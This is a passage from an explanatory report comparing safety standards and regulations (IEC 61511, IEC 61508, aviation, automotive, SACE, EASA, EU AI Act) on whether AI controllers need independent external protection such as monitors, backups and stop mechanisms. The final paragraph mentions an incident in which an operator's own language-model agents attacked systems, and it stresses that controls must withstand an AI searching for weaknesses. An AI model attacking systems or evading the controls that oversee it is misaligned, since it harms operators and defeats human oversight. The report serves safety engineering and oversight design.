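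An ordinary control system can claim very little risk reduction. The first edition of the standard kept its risk reduction factor below 10. The current edition allows 10 or less, according to Kenexis, a safety consultancy whose president sits on the American committee for the standard. SIL 1, the lowest level, starts just above 10, so a control system that does not meet the standard cannot qualify for it. Kenexis also expects a company that claims risk reduction to document and test the function, and HSE reminds operators that they must keep instrumented systems in good repair.

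### What the limit means for an AI controller

A fired heater warms a liquid by passing it through tubes in a furnace. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst, spilling the liquid into the flames. Suppose an AI controls the flow, and the company will accept a burst from loss of flow no more than once in 100,000 years.

The 2003 edition does not let the company assume that such a controller fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, and the current edition still limits this assumption in the same clause, as a further transcript from Kenexis shows. With 8,760 hours in a year, the AI counts as causing

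8,760 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 0.088 dangerous failures a year

or one in about 11 years. The protection therefore has to reduce the risk by a factor of

0.088 ÷ 10⁻⁵ ≈ 8,800

A safety instrumented system that did this alone would need SIL 3. If the control system also turns the flame down when a separate flow meter reads low, the company may claim a factor of 10 for that function. The safety system then has to provide the remaining factor of 880, which is SIL 2.

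Suppose tests show that the AI loses the flow only once in 1,000 years. The plant would then need a factor of only 100, but the company is not allowed to claim this and has to build the same safety system as before. A network like the shuttle's, which might pass 3,000 tests and support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, would be credited with a failure rate of only 1 in 10 as a protection layer. This is far stricter than the two-channel argument, in which the tests count in full.

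The company can avoid the limit by designing the control system to meet the standard's requirements for safety systems, but there is no accepted way to do this for an opaque neural network.

### How separate the protection must be

IEC 61511 also limits how many parts of one accident scenario may run through the control system, and Kenexis explains that the current edition allows two. The company may count two protective functions in the control system if something else, such as a broken pump, starts the scenario, but only one if a failure of the control system starts it. If an AI controlled the flow, raised the alarm and turned down the flame, and its own error stopped the flow, the company could count either the alarm or the flame reduction, but not both.

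The reason is common-cause failure. Kenexis has compared such arrangements using fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to combinations of failed parts. Two functions that share a central processor can together reduce risk by a factor of 100 only if they have separate sensors, input and output cards, and valves. Even then, the shared processor keeps them from reaching a factor of 1,000.

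A spare controller does not count as independent, because it shares parts and software with the main controller and takes over only when something detects that the main one has failed. A second copy of a neural network would be an even weaker safeguard against wrong decisions, because it would make the same mistakes on the same inputs.

If a company does not qualify its control system to the standard, the 2003 edition requires that system to be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. The two systems may exchange information, but they may share a sensor or valve only if an analysis shows the risk to be acceptable, since one broken valve could both create the emergency and prevent the response. Engineers must also look for causes of failure outside the electronics, such as material that plugs a relief valve and may also plug the safety system's sensors.

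This is the closest any of the standards considered here comes to a general duty, but it applies only where the hazard analysis calls for more risk reduction than the process and its ordinary controls provide. Part of the protection can be non-electronic, such as a relief valve or a mechanical overspeed device.

### Aviation's assurance levels

In aviation, designers have an incentive to separate functions but are not banned from relying on a single one. This incentive comes from the development assurance levels, A to E, which are separate from failure-rate targets.

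ARP4754A, SAE's recommended practice for developing civil aircraft systems (revised in 2023 as ARP4754B), lets designers meet a demanding development assurance level by dividing it between independent parts. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, they can develop one part to level A and the others to at least level C, or two parts to level B. Fenn and colleagues explain that designers usually develop the main function to level A and its backup to level C. With an AI component, designers could reverse this and give the simple backup the higher level, as they do with a monitor.

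The parts must be independent in both function and development. Functional independence means they work from different requirements, so one mistaken requirement does not affect both. Development independence means they have different designs, so one programming error is unlikely to appear in both. On the shuttle, a network that plans a path among pedestrians and a brake that checks only free distance would have different requirements. Separate teams using different methods could provide development independence.

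Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests some caution about the second kind of independence, because their students worked separately and still made some of the same errors. However, the aviation rule uses independence only to relax the rigour required of one part, while keeping the other at the top level. This relies less on independence than multiplying the parts' failure rates would.

The regulators' guidance on fail-safe design also supports using mechanisms outside the AI component. Fenn and colleagues report that it lists eleven principles, such as backups, warnings and error tolerance, and that a design usually needs to combine at least two. The AI itself still needs assurance. As under ASTM F3269, a neural network has to reach level C, which remains difficult.

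SAE and the European body EUROCAE are trying to fill the gap with ARP6983, a process for developing and approving aircraft products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025, and the drafts mainly cover models whose training ends before they enter service. If the finished standard gives regulators an accepted way to judge a trained network, designers will have a route to level C, which will make an external monitor easier to certify.

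### International standards on AI and functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment doing its job correctly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is a technical report, so it gives guidance and contains no requirements. It covers AI used inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions.

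The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assure class I with existing safety standards. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify other methods that give it the necessary properties. For class III, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods. The report also grades how an AI is used. The lowest grade is for AI that cannot affect a safety function because designers have segregated it and limited its behaviour. Separation therefore lets designers keep a class III network in a product without showing that it is safe.

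A technical specification, TS 22440, is intended to turn this guidance into requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its scope again includes non-AI functions that keep a system using AI safe. BSI, the British standards body, notes no change of scope from the original proposal. The specification therefore recognises external protection as an approach, alongside the use of AI within the safety function. It was still in preparation in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of part 3, which contains worked examples.

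IEC 61508, last published in 2010, is also being revised. The 61508 Association expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and IEC registered the software part for final approval in June 2026. According to the consultation draft of part 1, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the new edition will apply to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms if designers also meet the requirements of TS 22440.

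Class III is missing from that list, although designers may still assign a safety integrity level (SIL) to the hardware that runs such algorithms. If the final text keeps this wording, a company could not use part 1 to claim a SIL for a class III network and would have to place the safety function in something else. This would come close to requiring that safety functions be kept separate from the most opaque AI. The restriction would not apply where the risk is low enough for a single system to meet the target without reaching SIL 1, because the draft excludes such systems.

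### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 (2018), one of several standards car makers work with, covers faults in electronics and software and grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the most demanding. It lets designers split a level D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts. One permitted split assigns level D to one part and only ordinary quality management to the other, so a simple emergency brake could have to meet the whole safety requirement and the driving network none of it. Aviation does not allow such an uneven split, because it sets a minimum of level C on its own scale.

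ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, because a sensor or algorithm is not good enough for the situation or a person misuses the system in a foreseeable way. The Tempe crash was an example, since the driving system reported no failure. Engineers following the standard look for scenarios that make the system dangerous, to reduce the share that remains undiscovered. They can respond by improving the sensors or algorithms, restricting where the vehicle drives, or handing over to a driver. Only some of these remedies lie outside the AI component.

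ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. It calls for an assurance argument that the AI's remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk. Redundancy and monitoring are possible measures, alongside better data, training and testing. A manufacturer may support the argument without a monitor.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is even less prescriptive and does not require a particular technology or architecture. According to the National Academies, it requires evidence and reasoning for every safety claim, from design decisions to testing and mitigation. A company could argue that its driving network needs no separate brake, but it would have to explain in its safety case how the network alone achieves the claimed safety, and an assessor could reject the explanation.

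### SACE argues from the operating context down

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) begins with the place where a system will operate and reaches the AI component only near the end. The top claim in its safety argument is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This is divided into a claim about operation inside a defined context and another about operation outside it.

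For the shuttle, the inside argument would start with a description of the loop, its weather and traffic, and the shuttle's tasks. Engineers would look for hazardous scenarios there, such as a child running out from behind a parked van. They would then write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the shuttle must behave to prevent harm in these scenarios. It might require the shuttle to pass parked vans slowly enough to stop for anyone who appears between them.

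The engineers next turn the concept into requirements for each level of the design. The shuttle as a whole has to stay below a certain speed beside vans, its perception system has to detect a van from at least a certain distance away, and its brakes have to respond within a certain time. At every level, the engineers check whether the requirements preserve the original intent and whether a single cause could defeat several of them. A companion guide, AMLAS, covers the evidence for machine-learning components.

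The outside argument covers what happens when fog sets in or a diversion takes the shuttle off its loop. Engineers have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely, and has a strategy that keeps risk low beyond it. This resembles the job of a governance function, but Hawkins and colleagues do not specify which part of the system performs it. The National Academies warn that if the system uses machine learning to detect the boundary, the detector will make errors of its own.

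This structure does not require the designer to add an external mechanism, but it makes the need for one easier to see, because engineers derive the requirements from the hazards before assigning them to parts. If the evidence cannot show that the network meets the requirement for stopping beside vans, the engineers have to assign that requirement to another part or change the route. The guidance covers one system at a time and only up to deployment, so following it would not by itself have revealed the queue of robotaxis in San Francisco.

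### EASA and the EU AI Act

EASA, the European aviation regulator, published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team. It asks applicants to assure the learning process and to make the system's outputs explainable enough for the people who rely on them. Applicants must then decide whether this evidence covers the risk. If too much risk remains, they must plan a further layer of protection, and EASA suggests monitoring the AI's output and switching to a traditional backup. Whether an external mechanism is necessary therefore depends on the evidence about the component. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, its first step from guidance towards rules.

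The EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies (Article 15). Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the Act doesn't require redundancy. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee these systems and, as appropriate, interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in a safe state.

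The stop procedure is the closest the Act comes to an external mechanism, but the Act does not say that the control must work even if the AI component interferes with it. A careless reader of Article 14 might accept a button that sends a language model a request to stop, but such a button would fail both tests for an external mechanism.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and the management of electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Type-approved vehicles and aircraft are under separate rules, in which EU lawmakers have to take the Act's requirements into account. The shuttle company's email agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would not require the company to put a gate in front of its refunds.

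### Duty, reward or free choice

| Document | Status | External mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61511 | 2016 edition, amended 2017 | Duty where the hazard needs more risk reduction and the control system does not itself meet the standard |
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition; third expected early 2027 | Draft part 1 gives class III AI no route to a safety integrity level |
| ARP4754A and B | Revision B published 2023 | Rewarded: an independent monitor or backup lets the AI meet a lower level |
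| ARP6983 | Draft in 2025 | Concerns how to develop the AI component |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published 2024, guidance only | One of three recognised uses |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation in 2026 | To set requirements for those who use them |
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition | Rewarded: an independent part can carry the full requirement |
| ISO 21448 | Published 2022 | Free choice among several remedies |
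| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published 2024 | Free choice, with an assurance argument |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Free choice, with a safety case |
| SACE | Version 1.1, July 2026, guidance only | Free choice, with a safety case |
| EASA guidance | 2024; specifications proposed November 2025 | Needed if evidence about the AI leaves too much risk |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Backups permitted; people must be able to intervene |

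The stricter rules come from an industry that can usually shut down safely. A refinery loses money when its heater stops, but a cold heater is safe, so a simple device can protect it using little information about the process. A car in traffic has no equally simple way to become safe, and the standards for cars leave more to argument. This explains the difference better than a belief among car makers that their software is more trustworthy.

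The documents also give different reasons for separation. The main concern in IEC 61511 is that a system that causes an emergency cannot be relied on to end it. In aviation, the reason is that engineers can examine a simple part more thoroughly than a complicated one. Both reasons apply to conventional software, which is why the rules predate the current concern about AI, but the second is considerably stronger for neural networks.

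None of the documents rules out relying more on the AI component, and less on mechanisms outside it, in the future. The National Academies find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods discount rare events and cannot guarantee consistent performance in all conditions. They propose redesigning the components to keep a verified accuracy throughout the operating domain. If researchers achieve this, a company could qualify its AI under IEC 61511 or show EASA that no further layer is necessary.

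These rules hardly address attacks by a company's own language-model agents. The draft of IEC 61508 requires companies to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in the hazard analysis, but leaves the precautions against intruders to security standards. The AI Act's cybersecurity provision is also about unauthorised third parties. In the Hugging Face incident, however, the attacks came from agents that OpenAI itself was running. For such a component, "separate and independent" has to mean that the protection withstands a deliberate search for weaknesses, as the reference monitor concept requires. A refinery's safety system has never had to withstand such a search by its own controller.
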